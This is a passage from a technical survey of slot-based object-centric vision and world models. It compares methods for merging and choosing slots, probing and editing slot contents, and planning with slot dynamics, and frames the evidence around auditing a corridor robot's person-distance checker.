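The gain almost disappears on MOVi-E, where FG-ARI rises from 82.9% to 83.7% and mBO falls from 29.2% to 28.9%. Moon and colleagues say that merging is the main difficulty in these scenes, which contain many small objects, and that their method does little to reduce it. They blame the coarse grid of 24 by 24 patches and the lack of any signal that separates similar objects close together.

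The formula for $\delta_k$ may add to the problem. It sums error over the whole area of a slot, so two small people at the end of a corridor contribute little error, and the new slots can go to a large patterned wall instead. Dividing the error by area doesn't solve this. When Moon and colleagues tried it, FG-ARI on YouTube-VIS fell to 40.4%, and the model often put a person's head and torso in different slots.

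### Merging slots that cover the same object

Other methods let the model produce too many slots and then combine some of them. They differ in their criteria for combining two slots.

SOLV (2023) merges slots whose vectors point in nearly the same direction. This can reunite two halves of a white van, but it might also merge two nurses in the same uniform, whose slots may be as similar as those for two halves of one nurse. Moon and colleagues point out that a contrastive loss such as SlotContrast's pushes slots apart during training, so two slots on the same object may no longer be similar enough to merge. On MOVi-E, SOLV reached a frame-by-frame FG-ARI of 80.8% and SlotCurri 84.9%. Merging also cannot help when a scene has more objects than slots.

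Chatzisavvas and colleagues look at where the slots attend instead of what they contain. If $p_n$ and $q_n$ are the shares of patch $n$ that go to two slots, their overlap is

$$\frac{\sum_n p_nq_n}{\sum_n(p_n+q_n-p_nq_n)}$$

The algorithm merges the pair with the highest overlap, then recomputes the overlaps and repeats until none exceeds a threshold. The merged slot is an average of the two, weighted by how much attention each received, and its attention map is the sum of their attention maps. The threshold comes from the distribution of overlaps during training.

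In the earlier example with two identical slots on a nurse's tunic, the duplicates have an overlap of 0.28, compared with 0.08 for the tunic slot and the trolley slot. Two slots that divide every patch equally can have an overlap of at most one third, because shares must add up to one. But if one slot takes the tunic and another takes the trousers, with a clean boundary between them, the overlap is 0. This method therefore removes duplicates without joining two clean halves or merging two nurses whose slots are already well separated.

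Chatzisavvas and colleagues tested the merging step on still images, including single frames from the MOVi videos. Adding it to DINOSAUR raised mBO for individual objects from 44.0% to 47.8% on PASCAL VOC and from 42.4% to 48.4% on MOVi-C. Applying it only after training gave 46.0% on VOC, so much of the gain there depends on training with it. Switching off the surplus slots without merging them barely improved the class-level score, which suggests that each duplicate held information the other lacked.

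They leave FG-ARI out of their main comparisons because they consider it biased towards merging, but mention that their method raises it from 32.2% to 64.1% on MOVi-E. The increase could reflect that bias, or it could equally come from rejoining objects that 25 slots had split. FG-ARI cannot distinguish between the two.

Adding the merging step to SlotDiffusion, a model that generates images from slots, raised mean IoU from 57.2% to 64.5% but lowered mBO from 61.5% to 60.5%. Mean IoU is then higher than mBO, which is impossible if both are computed on the same set of objects, because mean IoU allows each slot to match only one object. A possible explanation is that mean IoU was averaged over matched pairs only. An object left without a slot after merging would then be dropped from the average instead of counting as 0, so the score could rise because of the error it is meant to detect.

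### Choosing the number of slots for each image

AdaSlot (2024) starts with many slots and learns which to keep, using a training loss that penalises the number of slots in use. Ouyang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *QASA*, point out that this penalty works against the reconstruction loss, which favours using more slots. In their comparisons, AdaSlot tends to divide images into coarse blobs.

QASA takes the choice of slots out of the loss. It computes a quality for each slot from the attention shares $A_{ni}$ alone:

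$$Q_i=\frac{\sum_{n:\,i\text{ wins }n}A_{ni}}{\sum_n A_{ni}}$$

A slot "wins" a patch if it has the largest share of it. In the original example with a nurse and a trolley, the tunic slot wins two patches with a share of 0.88 each and has 0.12 of the third, so its quality is 1.76/1.88, or 0.94. A duplicate whose share is always just below the largest wins no patches and has a quality of 0. During training, QASA selects slots from the highest quality downwards until they account for most of the image, skipping those that mainly repeat areas already covered. Only the selected slots are used in the reconstruction. After training, QASA no longer selects slots, so all of them compete for every patch and those that win none are unused.

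On MOVi-C images, QASA has an mBO of 46.9%, compared with 35.6% for AdaSlot and 47.3% for SPOT, a strong method with a fixed number of slots. On COCO photographs, where the number of objects varies more, QASA scores 36.7% and SPOT 35.0%. Raising the maximum number of slots from the usual 30 to 64 on MOVi-E lowered QASA's mBO only from 39.1% to 38.7%. This low sensitivity would suit a robot that moves between empty and crowded corridors.

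High quality in this sense means that a slot has sharp boundaries, so a slot that covers exactly two nurses, or exactly half of one, can score as high as a slot that covers exactly one. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests of QASA, selecting slots only by how much of the image they covered raised mBO by class on COCO from 25.9% to 34.5%, while mBO by individual object stayed at about 25%. The slots matched kinds of things more closely but were no better at separating individual objects. Selecting by quality as well raised the individual score to 35.0%, so it does help, but the paper has no count of merged objects to show by how much.

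These experiments treat every image separately, so they do not show that either the overlap method or QASA works on continuous video. Choosing the slot count frame by frame also brings back the problem of the hidden nurse, whose slot looks unnecessary until she reappears.

### Newer results and crowded scenes

Several later models score higher than SlotCurri, but they use different labels, from YouTube-VIS HQ, a version of YouTube-VIS with more precise masks. The table also includes results on OVIS, a dataset of crowded videos. A dash means no reported result.

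| Model | YouTube-VIS HQ, FG-ARI | YouTube-VIS HQ, mBO | OVIS, FG-ARI | OVIS, mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | 49.4% | 33.0% | 24.3% | 16.1% |
| RandSF.Q | 58.0% | 37.6% | 30.4% | 18.6% |
| Dual-State Slot Attention | 70.1% | 45.8% | – | – |
| Temporal Slot Activation | 76.3% | 54.2% | 61.2% | 34.0% |
| SemanticSlots | 77.5% | 62.8% | – | – |

The table leaves out SlotCurri's score of 44.8% because it comes from tests by Moon and colleagues, whose results aren't directly comparable. SlotContrast scores 38.0% in their tests and 49.4% here. The first four models in the table use the same small DINOv2 encoder, while SemanticSlots uses a larger one. Even so, models have improved a lot within a year.

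Crowded scenes remain difficult even with more slots. Nguyen and colleagues gave Temporal Slot Activation 22 slots on OVIS instead of seven, but its mBO was still 20 points lower than on YouTube-VIS HQ. OVIS videos can be as long as 500 frames, so part of the difference may come from losing track of objects over time.

If all objects count equally, an mBO of 62.8% guarantees only that 26% of them have an overlap of at least one half, because the rest could all be just below one half. The true share is probably much higher, but these comparisons rely on grouping, overlap and tracking scores, so recall at a threshold would have to be computed separately.

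SemanticSlots has the best scores, but its design also raises the most concern about merging. According to *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning*, most decoders receive only the slots, so each slot has to store where its object is. The SemanticSlots decoder also receives patch features from the current frame, so a slot can store what an object looks like and the decoder can find the matching patches. Slots taken from the first frame and never updated still fitted their objects 36 frames later, with a loss of only 1.4% in mBO. In a version whose decoder did not receive the patch features, mBO fell from 62.8% to 40.0%.

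The model also tends to use fewer slots than it has, which reduces splitting, especially of the background. But according to the paper, the method can confuse identical objects in the same scene. Its decoder follows the transformer design that Seitzer and colleagues had found to put similar objects into one slot. If a slot stores "blue tunic, dark hair" and no position, two nurses who fit that description both match it. Testing for this would require labelled footage of people in the same uniform standing close together, and a count of how many share a slot.

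## Testing what information each slot holds

Even if each of those nurses does get one slot, with a mask that fits exactly, the checker's readouts still work from the slot vectors, not the masks. A mask records which patches a slot drew on most, but not which facts ended up in the vector.

Information from outside a slot's mask can enter the slot in several ways. The softmax never gives a slot a share of exactly zero, so every slot takes in a little of every patch. The GRU carries over content from earlier rounds, when the slot still covered several objects. If the patch features come from a pretrained transformer, each patch already contains information from the rest of the image. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) measures this last effect by computing features for part of an image in two ways. Late masking runs the network on the whole image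 and then averages the features inside the mask. Early masking blocks attention across the edge of the mask at every layer, so nothing from outside can enter. If a classifier can predict something from the late-masked features but not from the early-masked ones, that information must have come from outside the mask.

Brady and colleagues suspect that when slots hold more information than they should, decoders don't use the excess, which would explain why masks stay accurate.

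### What GOLeWM's slots encode

Donninelli and Panizon tested what information each slot of GOLeWM holds on PushT, a task in which a pusher moves a T-shaped block. They froze the trained model and trained probes, which are readouts used for measurement, on 2,800 frames and tested them on another 1,200. Each probe predicted the pusher's position, the block's position or the block's angle from a single slot. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true values in one trained model, for a linear probe and, in brackets, a small neural network.

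| Slot, by what its mask covers | Pusher position | Block position | Block angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher | 0.999 (0.999) | 0.873 (0.917) | 0.526 (0.669) |
| Block | 0.688 (0.708) | 0.999 (0.999) | 0.934 (0.976) |
| Part of the block | 0.915 (0.967) | 0.963 (0.984) | 0.677 (0.839) |
| Background | 0.676 (0.966) | 0.884 (0.986) | 0.397 (0.897) |

The correlation $r$ between a prediction and the truth can be converted into a typical error, which is about $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the standard deviation of the true values. For example, if people's distances from the robot have a standard deviation of 2 m, a correlation of 0.999 means a typical error of about 9 cm, 0.963 about 54 cm and 0.873 about 98 cm. So the pusher's slot gives the pusher's position precisely, but the block's position only roughly.

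The 0.963 figure mostly reflects fragmentation, since that slot's mask covers part of the block. The background slot's result is more surprising, because the network could read both positions almost perfectly from values that contribute less than 0.01% of the four slots' total variance. The linear probe did worse there, perhaps because it used the raw values with a penalty on large weights. An auditor looking for leakage should therefore try a flexible probe as well as the checker's readout.

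The pattern also changes between training runs. In a third run, both the pusher's position (0.996) and the block's (0.998) could be read from one slot, as they could from a merged slot, although that model solved the task more often than the other two.

### Separating leakage from correlation

The pusher moves the block by touching it, so the two are often close together. A slot that encoded the pusher's position and nothing else would still allow a fair guess at the block's. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) therefore counts information about another concept as leakage only if it goes beyond what the true labels already share. Carried over to slots, the definition becomes

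$$\text{leakage}_{i\to j}=I(s_i;z_j)-I(z_i;z_j)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $s_i$ is the slot, $z_i$ is the true state of its own object and $z_j$ is the true state of the other object.

The simplest control is to train the same probe on the pusher's true position and see how well it predicts the block's position. Donninelli and Panizon don't report this, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The block's slot encodes the block's position almost perfectly, yet a linear probe on that slot predicts the pusher's position with a correlation of only 0.688. The correlation between the two true positions therefore can't be much higher than that. Correlation is the same in both directions, so the pusher's true position explains at most about 47% of the variation in the block's position, while the pusher's slot explains 76%.

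Some of the gap could come from a curved relationship that a linear figure misses but the network probes can capture. In another run, these probes recovered the block's position from the pusher's slot with a correlation of 0.846 (72% of the variation), compared with 0.917 (84%) in the run above. The pusher's slot contains the pusher's position almost perfectly in both runs, so anything that follows from that position alone should be available in both. The difference is therefore probably leakage, and the true amount could be larger.

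Two changes to the experiment would show whether information leaks between slots. First, a simulator can place the pusher and the block independently at random, so any correlation that new probes find in those scenes is leakage. Second, the test frames should come from separate recordings. Donninelli and Panizon split individual frames at random, so nearly identical frames could end up in both the training and test sets. An auditor can't place people at random in a corridor, but can film nurses with and without their trolleys.

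Without a baseline, ordinary correlation between attributes can be mistaken for leakage between slots. *Attribute-Conditioned Multimodal Slot Factorization for Controllable Fashion Retrieval* (2026) describes a clothing search system with one slot for each attribute, such as colour or pattern. Its linear probes scored 0.897 on a slot's own attribute and about 0.67 on the other attributes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labels alone give 0.690 on the other attributes, so correlation could account for the 0.67.

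Brady and colleagues use a score without such a baseline. They match each object to a slot, measure the share of the object's variation that the slot explains ($R^2$), and subtract the slot's highest $R^2$ for any other object. This was fair in their image experiments because the objects' properties were independent. On PushT they are not, so the score would penalise even a perfect slot.

Leakage is harmless if the readout doesn't use the leaked information, but training on correlated data doesn't discourage the readout from using it. Suppose a readout trained on footage in which nurses always push trolleys computes a nurse's distance as 80% of her own distance plus 20% of her trolley's. If she leaves the trolley 2 m away and stands at 0.9 m, the readout gives 1.12 m and the alarm does not sound.

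### Editing one slot or one object

Probes show what information can be extracted from a slot, but an auditor has to intervene to find out how the rest of the model uses the slot.

One way is to remove a slot and decode the others. Chatzisavvas and colleagues select the slots that overlap a target object, leave them out and generate the scene again. To insert an object, they add its slots to those of another image. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) makes the same kinds of edit to COCO photographs. Both works do this to edit pictures. For an audit, a natural score is the share of the change that falls outside the object's true mask $g$:

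$$\frac{\sum_{n\notin g}\lVert\hat{x}_n-\hat{x}'_n\rVert}{\sum_n\lVert\hat{x}_n-\hat{x}'_n\rVert}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{x}'$ are the decoded images before and after the removal. Some change outside the mask is correct, because the person's shadow should disappear too. A good score doesn't rule out leakage that doesn't affect the decoded image, so this test can supplement the probes but not replace them.

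Some slots contain explicit numbers for position and size, which an auditor might hope to use without training a readout. In *GeoCo-SAVi*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such numbers actually represent position and size. In an earlier model, Invariant Slot Attention, increasing the size number by 50% enlarged the drawn object's radius by only about 4%. Giving a slot the appearance of another object also shifted its position. After Huang and colleagues trained their decoder to follow the numbers, the same size edit enlarged the radius by 52%.

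Their results on MOVi-C video show that this kind of consistency does not guarantee accuracy. The position number matched the drawn object's centre to within 1.4% of the image width on average, but missed the true object's centre by 12%. With the 90-degree camera, the 12% error is almost half a metre at a distance of two metres. The editing scores also cover only the edited slot, so they would not reveal whether an edit changed other objects.

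Karnam and Sathish (2026), in *EditCLEVR*, change the scene instead of the slot. They rendered 20,000 pairs of images with three to six simple solids. In most pairs, one object changes in colour, material, size or shape and everything else stays the same. Linear readouts decode every object's attributes in both images. A pair passes the strict test if all attributes in the second image are decoded correctly and the only decoded change is the real one.

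| Source of the object vectors | FG-ARI | Edited object's vector changes most | Strict test | Strict test, swapped colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 86.9% | 57.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| DINOSAUR slots | 97.5% | 79.9% | 64.0% | 2.1% |
| DINO features averaged in DINOSAUR's masks | 97.5% | 33.1% | 11.2% | 0.9% |
| DINO features averaged in the true masks | – | 90.5% | 81.7% | 13.5% |

Slot Attention grouped the pixels well but almost never passed. A neural-network readout raised its pass rate to 26.9%, so part of the problem was the linear readout. The strict test is demanding because it covers 12 to 24 attributes at once. If errors were independent, a model that got each attribute right about 97.5% of the time would match DINOSAUR's 64.0% pass rate. Averaged over all the edit tests, DINOSAUR's pass rate fell from 58.9% in scenes with three objects to 29.5% in scenes with six.

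The second and third rows use the same masks, which were very loose: their average overlap with the true objects was 9.8%. Averaging features inside these masks gave poor results, but the slot vectors did much better. So a mask can also make a slot look worse than it is.

For the last column, Karnam and Sathish swapped the colours of cubes and cylinders between training and testing. Every model, including those that used the true masks, failed most of these 327 pairs, so slots can't be the main cause of the failures. The features or the readouts had tied shape to colour. A model used in a hospital would face the same kind of change if the staff got new uniforms.

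Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, retested readouts after changing the colour, texture or shape of a single object. They also altered whole images by cropping them, covering part with a grey square or adding more objects. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), which includes that study, reports that slots were generally robust when one object changed, but that results varied widely when the whole image changed. Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, tested planning in a similar way. Their slot model performed best with new object colours on PushT, but every model they tried failed when an object's shape changed. An auditor can't tell from success at planning which slot, if any, went wrong.

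None of the slot edits above tests the model's forecasts. To test them, an auditor could delete one person's slot before the dynamics network runs and compare everyone else's predicted positions with those predicted when the slot is kept. People step around each other, so removing one person can legitimately change where the others are predicted to go. The test should therefore use scenes in which people are too far apart to interact.

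### Attaching names to slots with few labels

Training a readout takes labels. Somebody has to supply them, or borrow them from a model that already has them.

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) uses a concept bottleneck, a model that first predicts concepts people can understand and then makes its decision from those concepts alone. A pretrained detector proposes boxes, and a pretrained concept model describes each cropped box and the full image. A linear classifier, the only part that needs training, decides from the combined descriptions. Each crop's description depends only on what is inside its box. The datasets are all photographs, including COCOLogic, which sorts COCO images into ten classes by logical rules about the objects in them. The method beats concept bottlenecks that describe only the whole image. But it uses no learned slots, and most of its ways of combining descriptions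 don't preserve which object had which concept, so a checker would need to keep each object's concepts separate.

Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026) do label slots in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*. Their SlotVAE divides each slot into blocks for coordinates, presence (whether the slot holds an object), shape, colour, size and material. The model learns to reconstruct all the images, but only a small fraction have labels. For those, an algorithm pairs slots with labelled objects, and a loss pushes each block towards the correct value. In CLEVR, a dataset of rendered solids, 1% of the labels means 700 of 70,000 images.

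*Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual reasoning* (Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel, 2026) presents a second system, D-OCB, which penalises correlations between the blocks and moves capacity to whichever property is lagging. The table shows accuracy on CLEVR, where the D-OCB results use DINOv2 features.

| Images with labels | SlotVAE, presence | SlotVAE, shape | SlotVAE, colour | D-OCB, colour |
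|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65.9% | 71.4% | 21.8% | 36.7% |
| 5% | 78.5% | 80.8% | 44.5% | 75.4% |
| 15% | 83.8% | 84.1% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| 100% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 91.4% | – |

With 1% of labels, some properties can be identified reliably and others can't. SlotVAE, for example, got size right 88.1% of the time. Much of D-OCB's lead seems to come from its pretrained features. In the second paper's own comparison at 1%, switching to DINOv2 raised a SlotVAE baseline's mean score from 55.0% to 75.3%, and D-OCB's design added only 1.8 points.

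Presence matters most for a rule about every person, because a slot wrongly marked as empty is left out of the check. Even with all the labels, 93.8% accuracy per slot means that the model gets all ten slots right only about 53% of the time, if errors are independent. Rules that combine several properties have a similar problem. With 1% of the labels, a program that learns rules from SlotVAE's output could find "contains a yellow sphere" but not "a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere". It needed 75% of the labels to find "a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube". Relations such as "left of" also need grounding. In *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) tried this in three Atari games with guidance from a language model.

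D-OCB did well on CLEVR-Hans3, a test that resembles the trolley problem. The training images contain misleading combinations of properties that are absent from the test images. With 5% of labels and a separate logical reasoner, D-OCB's accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 97.0%, while an ordinary image classifier's fell from 100% to 70.3%. With 1% of labels, though, D-OCB's test accuracy averaged 71.2% and varied by 18 points between runs.

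All these accuracies come from still images, and most from plain solids on a plain background. The exception is HAM10000, a set of skin photographs with one lesion each, where D-OCB gave the correct diagnosis 64.2% of the time with 15% of labels. When Tiwari and colleagues retrained SlotVAE on textured CLEVR objects instead of plain ones, shape accuracy reached 91% but colour accuracy only 22%. They also warn that D-OCB's compression removes fine detail. None of these experiments involves moving people who block one another from view, or distance in metres from a moving camera. However, an auditor can label 700 corridor frames with modest effort and measure the accuracy of "person", presence and distance directly.

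## Predicting and planning with slots, and what success at a task shows

The corridor checker also has to apply its readouts to slots that a dynamics model predicts for future moments. Research on such models mostly measures how often a simulated robot reaches its goal when it plans with them, not whether readouts work on the predicted slots.

### Predicting the next set of slots

The model receives the slots of recent frames and the actions so far, and outputs the slots of the next frame. Many current models do this with a transformer that alternates two kinds of attention, a design from OCVP, a video prediction model of 2023. Leaving out the small networks in between, the two steps for slot $i$ at time $t$ are

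$$r_t^i=\sum_{j}\alpha_t^{ij}\,v(s_t^j),\qquad m_t^i=\sum_{\tau\le t}\beta_{t\tau}^{i}\,w(r_\tau^i)$$

The first sum runs over all slots in the same frame and deals with interactions. If a trolley is rolling towards nurse A, her slot can take in information from the trolley's slot. The second sum runs over slot $i$'s own history and deals with motion, since A's speed follows from where she was in earlier frames. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ each add up to one, and the network computes them from the slots. In GOLeWM, the action joins the first sum as an extra vector. The output is a change that the model adds to the current slots:

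$$\hat S_{t+1}=S_t+\Delta S_t$$

The second sum works only if slot $i$ has held the same object throughout. After an identity switch, the slot that now holds A has a history that begins with B, so the model extrapolates a movement that neither object made.

In a rollout, the model predicts further ahead by using each prediction as its next input, and errors can build up along the way. Mosbach and colleagues train SOLD on its own predictions so that it learns to handle these errors. Donninelli and Panizon train GOLeWM on slots from real frames, so its own errors first enter the input during planning.

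GOLeWM's rollouts also start from a single frame. That may be enough when objects move only if the agent pushes them, but one frame does not show how fast a person is walking. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about velocity and gives its model several past frames.

### Searching for a plan

In most of these experiments the planner receives a picture of the goal. The encoder turns it into goal slots $S_g$, and the planner looks for actions whose rollout ends close to them:

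$$J(a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1})=\lVert\hat S_{t+H}-S_g\rVert^2$$

GOLeWM and several other models search with the cross-entropy method. GOLeWM's planner draws 300 random action sequences, rolls out each one, keeps the 30 with the lowest cost, and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. It does this 30 times, which makes 9,000 rollouts for one plan of 25 environment steps.

In *Slot-MPC*, Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke (2026) plan with a differentiable model, so they can compute how the cost changes with each action and adjust the actions directly. They start from an action sequence proposed by a second network trained on expert demonstrations. With limited training data, this worked better than sampling.

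The cost must compare each predicted slot with the right goal slot. GOLeWM compares each predicted slot with the goal slot of the same number. Slot-MPC first pairs predicted and goal slots to minimize the total distance between them, so two objects can swap slots without changing the cost.

The cost above depends only on the last predicted step, but a corridor robot would have to follow the one-metre rule at every step. For such a robot, searching through many candidates also gives model errors more chances to do harm. Suppose that 300 candidates all pass too close to a person, and the model wrongly predicts a safe distance for 1% of them. About three then get past the checker, and the planner may choose one of them.

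### From C-SWM to SOLD

C-SWM, which Kipf, van der Pol and Welling introduced in 2020, predicts each slot with a graph network. One small network, "edge", computes the effect of every other slot on slot $i$, and another, "node", combines the effects:

$$\hat s_{t+1}^i=\mathrm{node}\Bigl(s_t^i,\;a_t^i,\;\sum_{j\ne i}\mathrm{edge}(s_t^i,s_t^j,a_t)\Bigr)$$

C-SWM learns with a contrastive loss, without reconstructing images. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that the computation needed to model pairs grows with the square of the number of objects. Four slots have 12 ordered pairs, and 22 slots have 462. The computation for attention across slots grows the same way, but it is far smaller than for attention across hundreds of image patches.

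SlotFormer (2023) replaced the graph network with a transformer over the slots of several frames. OCVP then modeled interactions between objects separately from each object's motion, and SOLD added actions as an input. SOLD can predict the next 50 frames from a single frame, and in the published example it keeps track of a red sphere while the robot blocks it from view.

SOLD trains a policy on rollouts, and the policy then chooses actions directly, without searching for a plan at run time. Mosbach and colleagues tested it on two groups of robot-arm tasks. In the first group, the target is red, or the reddest object in view. SOLD succeeded in 89.4% of attempts on average, against 84.2% for TD-MPC2 and 81.7% for DreamerV3, two strong models with undivided states. In the second group, the target is the odd one out among several coloured objects, so the policy has to compare them. SOLD reached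 74.6% on these tasks, DreamerV3 33.1% and TD-MPC2 17.3%. A version of SOLD with an ordinary image encoder in place of slots reached 6.9%.

Slots do not always bring such a lead. In *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026) combined a C-SWM-style graph network with tree search. On two robot tasks, their system did about as well as EfficientZeroV2, the undivided model they based it on. They say the difficulty of dividing realistic scenes into objects is a major barrier to using the method in the real world.

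### Causal-JEPA hides whole objects

A dynamics model can reduce its training error a good deal by continuing each object's own motion and ignoring the others. Nam and colleagues try to prevent this by hiding objects during training. Causal-JEPA picks one or more slots and removes them from the whole recent history except the earliest frame. In place of slot $i$ at time $\tau$, the predictor receives

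$$\tilde z_\tau^i=\phi(z_{t_0}^i)+e_\tau$$

where $z_{t_0}^i$ is the slot in the earliest frame, $\phi$ is a learned linear map and $e_\tau$ encodes the time. The first term tells the predictor which object is missing. The predictor has to fill in the hidden history as well as predict the future. If A's slot is hidden while a colleague walks around her, the colleague's path contains information about where she stood.

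Nam and colleagues prove that the best possible prediction of a hidden slot must use what they call its influence neighbourhood, the smallest set of other variables that contains all the available information about it. They stress that these variables are useful for prediction but need not be true causes. The proof assumes that each slot corresponds to one object. If A's body takes up two slots and training hides one, the other slot is probably the best source of information about it. The predictor can then do well by copying, without learning how people react to each other.

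On CLEVRER, a set of computer-generated videos of colliding objects with questions about them, hiding objects during training helped most with counterfactual questions. Hiding four of the seven slots raised accuracy on these from 47.7% to 68.8%. With SAVi, a different slot encoder, hiding two slots raised accuracy from 41.1% to 60.2% but hiding four lowered it to 34.1%, so the right number to hide depends on the encoder.

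Nam and colleagues tested planning on PushT, the task with a pusher and a T-shaped block. Their strongest baseline is DINO-WM, which has no slots and predicts all 196 patch features of an image.

| Model | Input for each frame | Success on PushT |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 196 vectors of 384 numbers | 91.3% |
| Slots with DINO-WM's predictor | 6 vectors of 128 numbers | 60.7% |
| Slots with Causal-JEPA's predictor, nothing hidden | 6 vectors of 128 numbers | 76.0% |
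| Causal-JEPA, one slot hidden in training | 6 vectors of 128 numbers | 88.7% |

Causal-JEPA performs nearly as well as DINO-WM with about 1% of the input. Planning for 50 episodes took 673 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 5,763 for DINO-WM. Causal-JEPA still takes about 13 seconds per episode, so a robot that replans several times a second would need a much smaller search.

### Slot-JEPA predicts masks

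*Slot-JEPA* keeps the slots fixed and predicts only where they will appear. It computes a set of slots $s_1,\dots,s_K$ once from reference frames, then describes each later frame by masks. The feature vector of patch $n$ at time $t$ is approximately

$$Z_{t,n}\approx\sum_{k=1}^{K}m_{t,k,n}\,s_k$$

where $m_{t,k,n}$ is slot $k$'s share of the patch. The slots and the goal refer to the same fixed set, so no matching is necessary. The predictor also keeps a memory of earlier transitions in the same environment and retrieves those that resemble the current situation.

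The planning cost measures how far a mask has to move. Suppose a mask covers one patch. A pixel-by-pixel comparison finds two mismatched patches whether the prediction is three or six patches from the goal. *Slot-JEPA* instead uses a transport cost based on squared distance. With distance measured in patches, this rises from 9 to 36, provided that moving the mask has a lower cost than deleting it and creating a new one. The planner can therefore rank plans by how close they get to the goal. Without the transport cost, success on PushT fell from 92% to 82%.

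Slot-JEPA succeeded in 93 of 108 simulated robot-arm tasks. A model with the same predictor but patch features succeeded in 63, even though it received the true direction to the target until the gripper was within 30 cm.

Predicted masks would suit the nearest-point rule because they would mark which part of the future image a person will occupy. The checker would still need the depth of each point in that part, which a depth sensor cannot measure in advance. Fixed slots also allow little change in a person's appearance within a plan, for instance when someone bends down.

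### GOLeWM trains everything together

Most of the models above train the slot encoder first, usually by reconstruction, and the dynamics afterwards. GOLeWM trains both at once, without reconstruction. The encoder could therefore collapse, mapping every image to the same slots, which would make the next slots perfectly predictable and the loss zero.

GOLeWM prevents this with a second branch. A small transformer combines the slots into one vector for the whole scene, and a separate predictor forecasts that vector. A regulariser called SIGReg pushes the scene vectors towards a normal distribution with equal spread in all directions, which identical vectors cannot have. Since the scene vector is computed from the slots, the slots have to vary too. Another loss, content contrast, encourages the slot with a given number to attend to similar visual content in every frame.

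Donninelli and Panizon tested GOLeWM on PushT and three other simulated tasks. In Two-Room, a dot moves through a doorway. In Reacher, a jointed arm has to match a target position. In OGBench-Cube, a robot arm moves a cube.

| Model | Two-Room | Reacher | PushT | OGBench-Cube | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, undivided state | 84.3% | 82.7% | 84.7% | 67.3% | 79.8% |
| DINO-WM, patch features | 100% | 79.0% | 74.0% | 86.0% | 84.8% |
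| Slots trained by image reconstruction | 99.8% | 84.7% | 81.0% | 63.9% | 82.3% |
| GOLeWM, planning with its scene vector | 89.8% | 83.0% | 88.1% | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| GOLeWM, planning with its slots | 99.8% | 83.6% | 96.1% | 92.0% | 92.9% |

The last two rows come from the same trained models, so they give good evidence that slots are a better space to plan in than GOLeWM's own scene vector. The scores need context, though, because each goal is a picture taken 25 steps later in a recorded trajectory, so it is always close by and reachable. On OGBench-Cube, Nazirjonov and colleagues found that random actions succeed 48% of the time, because the task checks only the cube's final position, not the arm's.

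### Success with good slots and with bad ones

Such scores do not show that a robot's slots are sound, so an auditor cannot use them in place of labeled corridor video. DINO-WM reaches 91.3% on PushT without any slots, which means success at that task does not depend on having one slot per object.

In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov and colleagues directly tested whether better slots improve planning. They saved a SlotContrast encoder at several points during its training, then trained the same dynamics model and ran the same planner with each version. On PushT, success correlated strongly with FG-ARI (0.96), which measures how well the slots group foreground pixels by object, and with mBO (0.94). Once the slots were good, higher scores brought little extra success. On OGBench-Cube, the effect levelled off early. The large robot arm dominates the slot scores there, while success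 at the task depends on the small cube.

The correlation is strong, but all the versions come from training one kind of encoder. Later versions have cleaner masks, and they may also store positions more accurately. Either could explain the better planning. Separating the two would require comparing encoders whose masks differ but whose slots allow equally accurate position readouts.

A second experiment partly addresses this. VideoSAUR, the encoder in Causal-JEPA, visibly splits the objects in PushT across slots and mixes them with the background. Nazirjonov and colleagues trained dynamics models on both encoders, with and without the robot's own measurement of its state (proprioception), and hid zero, one or two slots during training.

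| Encoder | Robot state as input | None hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast, well-bound slots | No | 84.7% | 72.0% | 34.0% |
| SlotContrast, well-bound slots | Yes | 85.3% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| VideoSAUR, fragmented slots | No | 74.7% | 52.0% | 49.3% |
| VideoSAUR, fragmented slots | Yes | 73.3% | 85.3% | 83.3% |

Without either aid, well-bound slots lead fragmented slots by ten percentage points. With both aids, fragmented slots reach 85.3%, compared with 84.7% for well-bound slots without them. Each figure is based on 150 episodes, so the last two differ by one episode.

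Hiding slots helps only when the slots are fragmented and the predictor also receives the robot state. Nazirjonov and colleagues suspect that the predictor then relies on the robot state as a shortcut instead of learning how objects interact. In PushT, that state describes the pusher, one of the two things whose position matters. *Slot-JEPA* reports a similar case without slots, in which DINO-WM's success on PushT rose from 74% to 88% when the planner also received the goal state as numbers.

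Both findings can be true because planning on PushT requires something weaker than binding: the slots *together* must contain the positions of the pusher and the block, in a form that the dynamics model can predict and the cost function can compare. Better binding seems to make this easier, which would explain the correlation. Other sources of the same information can make up for poor binding, which explains the 85.3%.

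An auditor needs to know how much more often a robot succeeds with good slots than with bad ones. If a model has neither aid, success in an episode is 1.13 times as likely with SlotContrast's slots as with VideoSAUR's (84.7/74.7). If the fragmented model might have both aids, the ratio is 0.99, so success gives the auditor practically no evidence about which kind of slots the robot has.

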